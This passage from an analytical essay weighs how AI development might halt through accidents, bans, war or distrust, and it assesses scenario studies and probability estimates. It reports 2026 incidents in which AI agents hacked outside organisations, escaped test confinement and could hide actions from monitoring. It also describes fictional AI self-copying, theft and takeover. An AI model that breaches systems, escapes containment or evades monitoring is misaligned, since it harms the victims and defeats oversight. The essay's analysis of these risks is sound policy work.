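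They recommend "accident leveraging," which means working to make a ban more likely after an accident or a near miss, but they don't conclude that people should let any particular accident happen. This strategy would affect the choice between licensing, which tries to prevent accidents before a company releases a product, and liability, which makes the company pay for them afterwards. Someone who expects accidents to lead to a ban has a reason to prefer liability.

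But this reasoning could justify almost anything. Suppose an accident would kill 100,000 people, and a ban would reduce the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points. With eight billion people alive, the ban would save 800 million lives on average. Letting the accident happen would then look worthwhile if it raised the chance of a ban by more than one in 8,000. Nobody can estimate so small a change. The accident might not even raise the chance of a ban, because a frightened government might take over AI development and speed it up.

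Replying in *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come or may not be necessary. They also have practical objections. Companies could present a small accident as a technical glitch, and a huge one might come too late. There might be no warning, because a dangerous system could behave well until it was strong enough to take control. Campaigners who had done nothing to prevent an accident would also struggle to persuade anyone afterwards.

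Work to prevent accidents can also produce warnings. In October 2026 the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported a flaw that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The evaluators found the flaw by looking for weaknesses, without a disaster happening first. Published near misses like this probably persuade fewer people than a disaster would, but they weaken the case for letting accidents happen.

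Sterri and Skjelbred propose job losses as a better route to a ban. Widespread unemployment is harder to dismiss as a glitch, and labour movements can organise across borders. The losses would have to come quickly, because in a slow transition workers might blame themselves for not retraining and governments could calm them with small concessions. They admit that rapid job losses could also bring authoritarian governments to power or raise the risk of war, either of which would make an international ban harder to agree on.

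### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Straits Times reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

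The cause of the July intrusion was unusually clear. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. The published accounts describe computer intrusions but no deaths, and the companies could plausibly blame faulty test environments. A developer might be slower to admit causing a disaster that had killed people.

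Companies and officials responded within weeks:

| Date in 2026 | Response | Effect on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI announced a pause in some frontier training | About two weeks; its largest planned run waited until August 28 |
| August 31 | Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| Early September | Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI | None known |
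| September 12 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier" | Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators |
| September 20 | OpenAI began a pause in training its most capable models | 11 days |
| September 28 | News broke that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | One release withheld |
| September 29 | Six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors | No legal force |
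| September 30 | An official confirmed a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry into AI companies | None known |

OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* gives the dates of its August pause, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) says that the company also moved resources to safety work. Reuters reported the FTC inquiry and, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, the shelved release. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

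Both of OpenAI's training pauses have ended. During the September pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline training environments and several layers of isolation. METR and Redwood had not verified the company's fixes for the weaknesses they had reported. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, roughly a seventh of the six months requested in the 2023 open letter.

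The pauses therefore resemble the grounding of the 737 MAX much more than they resemble a ban. OpenAI treated the incidents as a containment problem, fixed the containment and carried on. The shelved release is also weak evidence of a halt, because a company can withhold one model from the public while it trains the next.

Opinion among the people who build AI did change. Cappelen and colleagues quote Amodei as saying in 2024, "We don't have clear and present danger." In his September essay, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier." Pacing would slow AI development, but the companies did not agree to stop it.

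### Did governments move towards a ban?

The American government has not restricted AI development. The companies that signed the accord promised to "self-police," according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. President Trump has resisted calls for stronger oversight, and one of his executive orders rules out requiring companies to get a license before releasing a new model.

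In late September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that some employees of AI companies support the bill, including an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer who expects AI to cause an existential catastrophe on its current path.

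The bill's pause could easily become a halt. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. Until then, nobody could train or modify a system whose training takes at least 10²⁵ computing operations, or release one that was not already in use. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵, so the pause would cover far more than the newest systems.

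The bill is still in committee, but Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, after Sanders introduced it, and he plans to revive it in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Trump could still veto it. The election result is poor evidence that voters had reacted to the hacking incidents, since many opponents of data centres have other worries.

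### Did investors pull back?

Investors became more cautious after the incidents, but probably not because of them. OpenAI had hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. It cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion, and by November 6 it had received $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). It had raised $122 billion in March. Some investors also lowered their valuation of Anthropic's planned share offering from about $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026).

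The timing suggests that the cooler mood had another cause. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their first incidents in July, but Reuters dates the change in mood to the month before the November funding. Nairametrics links OpenAI's lower target to doubts about the enormous cost of AI infrastructure. The incidents may still have contributed indirectly, because companies earn nothing from a model they shelve.

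Funding did not stop either. OpenAI's valuation was 47% higher in November than in March. Its revenue grew by about 50% between the second and third quarters, to $10 billion, but its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. The largest cloud companies also kept increasing their capital spending.

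### Would a ban hold across rival countries?

No government imposed a ban in 2026 that its rivals would have had to match, so there is no evidence from that year on whether a ban would hold across rival countries. Sanders and Casar's bill calls for international agreements to prevent other countries from developing superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Without such agreements, Chinese developers could continue despite a US ban.

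Each country would want proof that the other had stopped. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that governments could verify many kinds of agreement, even at short notice, if they badly wanted to. Inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras in data centres. But most of the technical methods need years of research, and developers might secretly split one large training run across many small data centres, so Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors would have to monitor fairly small sites too.

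The most reliable method may be the crude one that Barnett (2026) describes in *The Closing Window*, in which countries would disconnect their AI chips and let rival inspectors check that the chips had no power. This would also stop everyone from using existing AI systems, so governments would probably accept it only in an emergency. The United States and the Soviet Union did let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust, but only after years of negotiation.

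Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build an "Off Switch," the legal and technical means to stop AI development, before deciding whether to use it. Barnett, Scher and Thiergart all wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. Because Barnett and Scher favour a worldwide halt, their admission that it would be difficult is more persuasive than their optimism that it could work.

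### Could the disaster come too late?

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett asks whether governments that wanted to restrain AI would still be able to. He lists 15 developments that could make it difficult or impossible to ban training runs above a set amount of computing power. One is dependence on AI. As companies, armies and ordinary people come to rely on it, the immediate drawbacks of restraint become more obvious, and governments may face popular opposition. OpenAI's figures imply that about 1.2 billion people already use ChatGPT each week.

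Barnett's proposed ban would leave existing systems running, so someone who depends on today's ChatGPT would not lose it. Dependence on current AI is therefore only a weak reason to keep developing better AI. Investors have more to lose, because they have paid for data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving. But after a disaster, governments might have to shut down the system that caused it. If hospitals and banks relied on that system, their dependence would be a much stronger obstacle to shutting it down.

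Some of Barnett's other concerns look more serious. He cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. Suppose a ban covers training runs above 10²⁵ operations, and a dangerous model currently takes 100 times as many. A developer could train that model within the limit after about four years at the lower rate of improvement, or little more than a year at the higher rate. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research into more efficient methods.

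Controlling a dangerous model would be even harder once it exists. According to Barnett, a model that took 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on just a few, and its developer could not prove to a rival country that it had deleted every copy.

A worse disaster should make it easier to persuade governments to ban AI development, but the ban may come too late. A worse disaster probably requires a more capable system, which by then already exists and may have spread. Barnett says that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so he wants governments to start tracking chips now.

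### How severe and how clear would the disaster have to be?

A disaster would probably have to kill thousands of people, or cut off power or banking across several countries for weeks, before a ban became likely. Even that might not be enough. The sedative thalidomide harmed at least 10,000 babies in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and governments responded by requiring stricter drug testing rather than ending drug development. AI also offers larger commercial and military rewards than most drugs.

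For a disaster to lead to a halt, investigators independent of the company responsible would need to show, probably within weeks, that an AI system had caused the harm and that no criminal or foreign government had ordered it. American and Chinese officials would both have to believe them. If either government suspected an attack by the other, the disaster could easily speed up the race to develop AI.

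Repeated disasters might persuade officials more than a single larger one. After a first disaster, a company could promise a fix, as OpenAI did in 2026. If another company's system then caused similar deaths despite that fix, officials would find it much harder to blame the deaths on one firm's mistake. For a halt to follow, the disasters would also have to happen before dangerous models had spread too widely for governments to control.

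## What do scenario studies say about a halt?

Three recent scenario studies describe ways AI progress could slow or stall by 2030, but none estimates how likely this is. The main causes they give are technical limits and disappointing returns. War and public distrust also appear, but they usually slow development or restrict who can use AI rather than stopping it. Scenarios are still useful for thinking about a halt because they combine causes, such as a war that begins when the public already distrusts AI.

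### How to build a set of scenarios

A scenario study describes several possible futures. Many use a method called morphological analysis:

1. Choose the drivers, which are things that matter a lot and could go either way.
2. Give each driver a few possible states.
3. List every combination of states and discard those that don't fit together.
4. Group the remaining combinations and write a story for each group.

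The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, built its "Advanced AI: Possible Futures" scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. It started with 25 candidate drivers, kept nine and turned each into a yes-or-no question. One asks whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster. Another asks whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have agreed on binding limits to AI development. The nine questions have 512 (2⁹) possible combinations of answers.

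The staff then looked for sets of two or three answers that didn't fit together. For example, they ruled out an all-out AI race between the American and Chinese governments in a world where AI could not speed up AI research, because they thought neither government would then treat AI as an urgent security matter. That rule alone removes 128 of the 512 combinations. They sorted the rest into about ten groups, partly to avoid overwhelming readers, and revised the stories with the help of 20 experts. The final version has five scenarios, each with two endings.

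*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British government's science office (GO-Science), uses a similar method. The first edition had five drivers with two extreme outcomes each, which made 32 combinations. Thirteen passed consistency checks, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition has six drivers and also presents five scenarios.

### The OECD's four scenarios

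*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents four scenarios written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, includes these scenarios.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | How it could happen |
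|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | Diminishing returns, too little computing power or other inputs, a significant drop in AI investment, or no major new algorithms |
| Progress slows | Act as useful assistants on well-defined tasks | Current methods yield less, and investors see lower returns |
| Progress continues | Do many professional tasks that take people a month | Larger training runs and new algorithms keep working |
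| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at mental work | Major breakthroughs, with AI increasingly helping to build AI |

A significant drop in AI investment is therefore one possible cause of a stall, but the Safety Report's summary doesn't explain what would cause the drop. It also doesn't list war, societal collapse or public distrust as causes of a stall. It compares a stall to the speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off at about 500 knots after 1960 because of practical limits. This suggests that the OECD's researchers were mainly thinking of a technical plateau.

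Elsewhere, Bengio and colleagues describe a way for distrust to reduce investment. Consumers' trust in AI systems is low on average, and many businesses struggle to adopt them. If revenue is disappointing, companies may sharply cut their spending on larger models. The computing power used to train the largest models, which has grown about fivefold a year, would then grow much more slowly. Customers could cause this by deciding not to pay for AI, without anyone campaigning against it.

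Hobbs and colleagues treat public opinion and economic conditions as background factors that could affect any of the four scenarios. They say geopolitical fragmentation could cut off computing power, data and skilled people, or could lead governments to invest more, and that both the direction and the size of the effect are uncertain. This is a fair reason not to tie war to a single scenario, but the scenarios don't show how a war would affect AI development.

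The OECD scenarios are also hard to apply to a halt because they classify futures by how capable AI becomes, not by what stopped development. The "progress stalls" scenario would cover both researchers running out of ideas and a war destroying the chip factories, even though after a war researchers could resume as soon as they had chips again.

The OECD's scenario of stalled progress is also out of date in assuming that capabilities stay roughly where they were in late 2025. According to the Safety Report, the longest software tasks that AI systems could complete about half the time in 2025 took people 2.5 hours, by METR's measure. GO-Science gives 12 hours for February 2026. A halt now would leave people with much more capable systems than those in the OECD's scenario.

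### War, collapse and distrust in the CFG scenarios

None of the ten endings in CFG's *The future of AI* is a clear case of a halt caused by war, societal collapse or public distrust, though a few come close. The endings belong to five scenarios: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms race and Take-off.

Plateau comes closest to a halt. AI companies run short of good training data, while a trade war and fears of recession make investors less willing to fund larger data centres. In one ending, the leading company's biggest training run disappoints in 2027, AI shares crash, and nobody trains a new large model in 2028. But the main cause is technical, and investors start to return within about a year. The scenario also has an investment drought by late 2026, whereas actual AI spending doubled that year. A drought could still come later for the same reasons.

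In Plateau's other ending, a research group breaks the safeguards on a powerful open model, and hackers use the uncensored versions that spread online to attack businesses and local governments. The public turns against the whole AI industry. Governments ban the open publication of large models, but companies train stronger ones for cyber defence. CFG assumes that, despite the public's distrust, the computing power used for training grows faster in 2029 than its previous trend.

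Diplomacy is the scenario in which the public's fear has the most influence. In late 2027 an AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000. The US president asks companies to pause new releases, and governments hold a summit, but companies resume work on more capable systems by the middle of 2028. The United States and China later restrict the public release of more capable models, but neither bans development inside companies, because each fears the other would get ahead. The real incidents of 2026 came more than a year earlier than this fictional one, and the pauses that followed were shorter.

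*Arms race* includes an ending called "Hot war", in which China invades Taiwan in 2028, explosions destroy chip plants, and Chinese strikes hit American data centres. According to CFG's notes on the scenario, the war slows the growth of computing power and abruptly halts progress in automating AI research. The story ends while the fighting continues, so it leaves open how long the interruption lasts and who rebuilds the plants.

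Take-off describes an existential catastrophe that does not halt AI development. AI systems seize control in 2032. By 2196, only 220 million people are left, and the machines have spread to hundreds of star systems. None of the ten endings has a societal collapse that stops AI development.

### Why these causes were not among the main drivers

CFG considered three of these causes: a public backlash, a global economic crisis, and a Chinese invasion or blockade of Taiwan that disrupts chip supplies. It left them out of its nine drivers because it wanted drivers that were as independent of each other as possible, and it classified all three as "upstream", meaning that they affect AI mainly by changing something else. Its threshold for a backlash was also very high, since more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens would have to want to shut down AI progress completely. Even the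 level of concern that Pew found among Americans falls well short of that.

This choice makes sense for a public backlash, because one of the nine questions covers the international agreement that a backlash might produce. It works less well for war and recession, because none of the questions is about money or chips. If a war stopped the supply of chips, the only change in the answers might be that AI never learned to speed up AI research, which would also be the answer if AI development reached a technical plateau.

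GO-Science gives war and distrust a somewhat larger role. In its Open Frontier scenario, progress slows after 2028 because conflict disrupts supply chains. In Slow Burn, a market correction in 2028 and public opposition both hold AI back, though the opposition mostly limits how much AI is used. But even the lowest score on the study's capability scale represents systems substantially more capable than those of 2026, so none of its scenarios can include a halt that starts soon. GO-Science also says that public trust could be especially important if distrust led to major government intervention, but it puts such intervention outside the study's scope.

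None of these studies has distrust stopping AI, but this is weak evidence that it won't, because the studies share some contributors and therefore some assumptions as well as knowledge. Hobbs and Docherty, who worked on the OECD paper, also contributed to CFG's scenarios, and two of its other experts, Tom Davidson and Anson Ho, helped write the Safety Report.

### An example with two drivers

For example, a scenario study could combine two drivers to give four futures. The first driver is whether a major war stops most chip exports from Taiwan for at least a year. The second is whether public trust is high or low, where "low" means that most voters in the leading AI countries want development to stop. (China doesn't hold competitive elections, so officials' opinions would matter more there.)

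| Future | What happens to AI investment | Early signs |
|---|---|---|
| No major war, high trust | Grows for as long as companies expect a profit | Towns approve data centres, and lenders treat them like other large buildings |
| No major war, low trust | Moves to friendlier places, or collapses if all the leading countries ban development | A national moratorium gains support in both American parties, and the United States and China discuss inspections |
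| Major war, high trust | Spending on servers falls for lack of chips, while governments pay for new chip factories | Insurers stop covering ships bound for Taiwan, and legislatures quickly approve money for factories |
| Major war, low trust | Private investment collapses, and most public money goes to weapons | Insurers stop covering the same ships, but legislatures refuse to subsidise AI and reserve scarce chips for other uses |

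Total spending could be a misleading sign of a halt if there were a war and public trust were high. Governments might spend hundreds of billions of dollars on chip factories, so AI investment could stay high for years while the supply of computing power barely grew. The number of new AI chips would be a better sign.

Some early signs would fit more than one scenario. For example, banks might charge data centres more for loans because they fear a war, local opposition or poor profits. Fear of a war over Taiwan should also make loans more expensive for carmakers and phone makers, which need chips too, while distrust of AI should not.

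The two drivers also affect each other. A government at war could persuade voters that they need AI for defence, which would turn low trust into high trust. An AI weapon that killed civilians by mistake could do the opposite. The example omits whether AI methods keep improving. If they stopped improving, investment could fall even with peace and high trust. Adding this as a third yes-or-no driver would double the number of futures to eight, and ten drivers would give 1,024. Published studies therefore group their combinations and describe only a few of the futures.

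### Detail makes a story more convincing and less likely

Each detail added to a story is another thing that could turn out to be false, but details can also make the story easier to believe. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this at a forecasting conference with 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The combination cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, because it includes the suspension. But the invasion gave people a reason for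 the break, which made it easier to imagine.

"Hot war" has many more steps. The American and Chinese governments start secret AI projects with their leading companies, China steals American models, the United States rejects a pause, China invades Taiwan, and Chinese missiles hit American data centres. If each of these five steps had a 70% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole story would have a 17% chance (0.7⁵). The 70% figure is only an illustration, and some of the steps are probably much less likely.

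A war could cut off Taiwan's chips without stolen models or strikes on data centres, so the broader risk remains even if a story that includes those events seems far-fetched. People may also underestimate a risk because they can't think of how it would happen, and a scenario gives them at least one way.

### Does "plausible" mean anything about probability?

Hobbs and colleagues call all four of their scenarios plausible because the evidence is too weak to rule any of them out. This does not mean that each has a 25% chance. If they had split "progress stalls" into a stall caused by war and one caused by technical limits, there would be five scenarios. Giving each an equal chance would then raise the total chance of a stall from 25% to 40%, only because the scenarios were divided differently.

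Counting the scenarios that include a war is no better as a way to estimate likelihood. CFG says it left out one combination of answers "not because it is unlikely" but because others were more relevant to policy. It considered giving the scenarios probabilities but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to take each future seriously.

Defenders of scenario studies reply that the scenarios are for testing plans, not for forecasting. GO-Science wants officials to ask how a policy would perform in each future. Suppose a hospital relies on an AI model that runs in one company's data centres. Its managers can see that a backup would be sensible without knowing the probability of the "Hot war" scenario.

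I think this is a good reply for cheap precautions, but expensive ones require at least a rough probability. Suppose a government could spend $10 billion on a reserve chip factory that would save the country $200 billion in a war over Taiwan and nothing otherwise. The factory is worth building only if the chance of war is above 5%. A scenario study can show that the factory would help in a war, but not whether the risk is above 5%. GO-Science argues that calculating probabilities cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty, but the government doesn't need to resolve it. If reasonable estimates of the risk ranged from 10% to 30%, it should build the factory despite the disagreement.

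## How can the probability of a halt be estimated?

A forecaster estimating the probability of a halt needs to know how likely each possible cause is and how likely that cause would be to stop AI development for years. The scenario studies give neither number. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders published numbers in 2023 for a related question, whether transformative AI would arrive by 2043. By their figures, there was about a 40% chance that a war, pandemic or depression would delay it past that date. The chance of a halt is lower, because even a short delay could push AI past the date.

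### The 2023 estimate

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK and at OpenAI, wrote their paper for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The judges thought the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 was between 10% and 45%. The paper defines "transformative AGI" strictly, as AI that must do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less, and must already be in use on a large scale.

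The paper lists ten conditions that the world would have to meet and gives each a probability, assuming the world has met the earlier ones. Multiplying the ten probabilities gives the chance of transformative AGI by the date.

| Condition | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI learns tasks faster than people do | 40% | Not needed |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
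| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% | 90% |
| Companies build enough chip factories and power stations | 46% | 99% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| AI systems do not cause a delay themselves | 90% | 95% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 95% |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 98% |
| All ten | 0.4% | 41% |

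The 30% risk from war comes from a 40% chance of a severe war and a 75% chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past the date (0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30). Neither man claims expertise on war, so they relied on other people's forecasts. In July 2021, for example, six forecasters with strong records gave a median 14% chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan killing at least 100 people within five years. At the same rate, the chance over 15 years would be 36% (1 − 0.86³).

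Based on these forecasts, they leaned towards about a 30% chance of a Chinese attack on Taiwan and a 10% chance of a global war. They settled on 40% for a severe war of any kind, because a country about to lose its power to a rival's AGI might attack first. They call this a substantial increase. But if the two risks were independent, the chance of at least one would already be 37% (1 − 0.7 × 0.9), so the fear of a rival's AGI adds very little unless nearly every global war would start over Taiwan.

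They count one depression that slowed technology in about 200 years of American history, which suggests a 10% chance of another within 20 years. They assume half of such depressions would delay AGI past the date, which gives a 5% chance of such a delay.

Their pandemic figure combines two risks of 5% each. The first is a natural pandemic as bad as the 1918 influenza. The yearly chance of one is about 1%, or 18% over 20 years, but they use a lower figure because they expect AI to help with vaccines and other defences. The second is a severe engineered pandemic, for which the forecasts they found implied a chance of roughly 2% to 6%. The probability of avoiding both is about 90% (0.95²).

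The chance of avoiding derailment by war, pandemics and depressions is then 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 60%. Including the risks of regulation and AI-caused delay lowers this chance to about 38%. AI-caused delay could happen if an early AGI, still too expensive for most work, warned people to slow down.

In Chalmers's terms, the disasters are situational defeaters, while regulation and AI-caused delay are motivational ones. By these figures, the disasters have a 40% chance of derailing AGI and the motivational defeaters have a 37% chance (1 − 0.70 × 0.90). The estimate therefore slightly contradicts Chalmers's opinion that motivational defeaters are more likely.

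Derailments also aren't the main reason the paper's overall estimate is so low. The five technical conditions alone have a joint probability of about 1%, so AI development would almost certainly miss the 2043 date even without wars, pandemics, depressions or regulation.

By 2100, the chance of avoiding derailment by all three kinds of disaster rises to 84%, even though 77 years leave far more time for a war than 20 do. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reason that a disaster could stop AGI development for decades and still leave time to finish before 2100. Only a lasting inability to build AGI, or a lasting lack of interest in it, would matter on that timescale.

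### Do the disasters come together?

Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one assumes that the earlier disasters did not derail AI. But the figures for pandemics and depressions come mostly from how often such events have happened, including during wars. The 1918 influenza, for example, spread during the First World War. Some of the risk from pandemics may therefore already be counted in the risk from war.

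This double counting has a limited effect. If pandemics and depressions derailed AI only in futures where a war had already done so, they would add nothing to the risk, and the chance of avoiding all three would be 70% instead of 60%. At the other extreme, if no two of the three derailed AI in the same future, their risks would add up (30% + 10% + 5%), and the chance would be 55%.

The connections between the risks matter more once regulation and AI-caused delay are included. Depending on how the five risks overlap, the chance of avoiding them all could be anywhere from 15% to 70%, whereas multiplying the chances of avoiding each one gives 38%. It is also hard to guess whether war would make regulation more or less likely, because a war could strengthen or weaken the case for restricting AI.

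### How the risk changes with the time left

Estimating the chance of severe war over the next five years from a 40% chance over 20 years requires knowing how the risk is spread over time. The simplest assumption is a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of war is the same each year if no war has happened yet. The chance of getting through 20 years without a severe war is 60%, so the chance of getting through one year is 0.6^(1/20), or 97.5%. The hazard rate is therefore about 2.5% a year.

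| Years ahead | Chance of severe war | If 75% of such wars cause AI to miss the date | If all of them do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 12% | 9% | 12% |
| 10 | 23% | 17% | 23% |
| 20 | 40% | 30% | 40% |

Someone who expects transformative AI within five years should therefore worry much less about war derailing it than someone who expects it in 20. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise readers who expect it within five or ten years to substantially lower their estimates of all the derailment risks.

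But a shorter delay is enough to miss a nearer deadline, so the 75% may be too low. Suppose a milestone needs twice today's computing power and is expected in a year, just before the deadline. If a war halved the supply of new chips and the supply stayed at that level, companies would need two years instead of one unless their methods improved, and they would miss the deadline. But even if every severe war caused AI to miss a five-year deadline, the risk would be only 12%, less than half the 30% risk over 20 years.

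Losing Taiwan's factories to a war a month before the milestone might not delay it at all if the necessary chips were already running in American data centres.

The hazard rate may also change over time. In May 2023, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 5% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2025, 29% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. These figures imply a 25% chance between 2025 and 2030 if no invasion happens by 2025, and a 15% chance between 2030 and 2035 if none happens by 2030. The annual risk is therefore about 5.7% in the first period and 3.3% in the second. On these figures, a constant rate understates the risk to an AI system due in the late 2020s and overstates the risk to one due in the late 2030s.

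### Would Taiwan still matter if chip production had expanded?

The estimated chance of a derailing war depends heavily on Taiwan, because nearly all advanced AI chips come from there. But the estimate also assumes that the world is otherwise on track for transformative AGI, which includes a massive expansion of chip production. A critic in an online discussion of the paper argued that these two points are in tension, because if companies had built enough factories to run AGI across the whole economy, many would probably be outside Taiwan, and losing the island would do less damage.

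In reply, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's side of the discussion called this a great criticism and said that their estimate of the risk from Taiwan might be too high because they had relied too much on where factories are today. If only half of severe wars caused AGI to miss the date, instead of three-quarters, the risk from war would fall from 30% to 20%, and the chance of avoiding all three kinds of disaster would rise from 60% to 68%.

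The objection is stronger for the late 2030s than for the next few years. TSMC is still expanding mostly in Taiwan, so a large increase in chip production has not yet made the industry much less dependent on the island.

The same critic also objected to the estimate for regulation. Strict rules would probably slow the development of algorithms and chips, so a world that had met all the technical conditions is likely to be one without strict rules, and the remaining risk from regulation should be lower. But the paper expects more regulation because people might demand rules only after AI became very capable. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

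Another objection was that if the technical conditions have only a 1% chance of being met by 2043, then in the rare futures where they are met, this probably happens close to that date, leaving little time afterwards for a war or pandemic. The reply was that derailments can come earlier. The estimate is the probability that something will interrupt a world that would otherwise have reached the milestone, so a pandemic in 2025 would count.

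The critic also pointed out that the paper includes events that could slow AI development but gives no separate probability to events that could speed it up. An international race, an economic boom or a scientific breakthrough by an early AGI might put the world on track for transformative AGI by 2043 when it otherwise would not have been. If each had a 5% chance of doing so, the probability of transformative AGI by that date would be about 14% rather than 0.4%. If each had a 1% chance, it would be about 3%.

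The reply was that including such events would be very reasonable. How much they matter depends on how far behind the world would otherwise be, since a boom can make up for a two-year delay more easily than a 20-year one. The same kind of event, such as a war, can either slow AI development or speed it up, which matters when estimating the probability of a halt.

### How have the technical assumptions held up?

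Technical progress affects the chance of derailment because it changes how long AI development must go without a disaster. Some of the paper's technical assumptions now look too pessimistic, particularly about money and electricity. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought raising $100 billion or $1 trillion for a speculative project might be "wildly difficult" if the investment had to go through a single company. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026.

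They were also unsure how much electricity transformative AGI would need, and considered amounts from less than the output of one large power station to more than that of 10,000. They estimated a 95% chance that the world would supply 10 gigawatts if AGI needed that much, and a 67% chance that it would supply 100 gigawatts if needed. AI data centres already have about 30 gigawatts of capacity, so the world can already supply the lower amount.

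Self-driving cars were one of their main examples of slow progress. By April 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week. This weakens the comparison, although it doesn't show that Waymo's cars are as cheap as human drivers.

The biggest question is whether AI is now speeding up its own development. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that early systems would speed it up much, because earlier tools such as chip-design software had never led to a sudden jump in progress. A METR report on AI research at Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, suggests otherwise. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that its AI was improving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI.

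*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025 and estimated that it had plausibly sped up by a factor of about 1.3 to 3. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic said that the most important evidence was proprietary and could help competitors. Outsiders therefore cannot check the most important parts of the report.

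Naam, however, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI does far better on tests than in real research. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's tests had predicted. Tests tend to use tasks with clear right answers, whereas real work is messier. He had little comparable data from Anthropic, so AI could be speeding up research there more than at its competitors.

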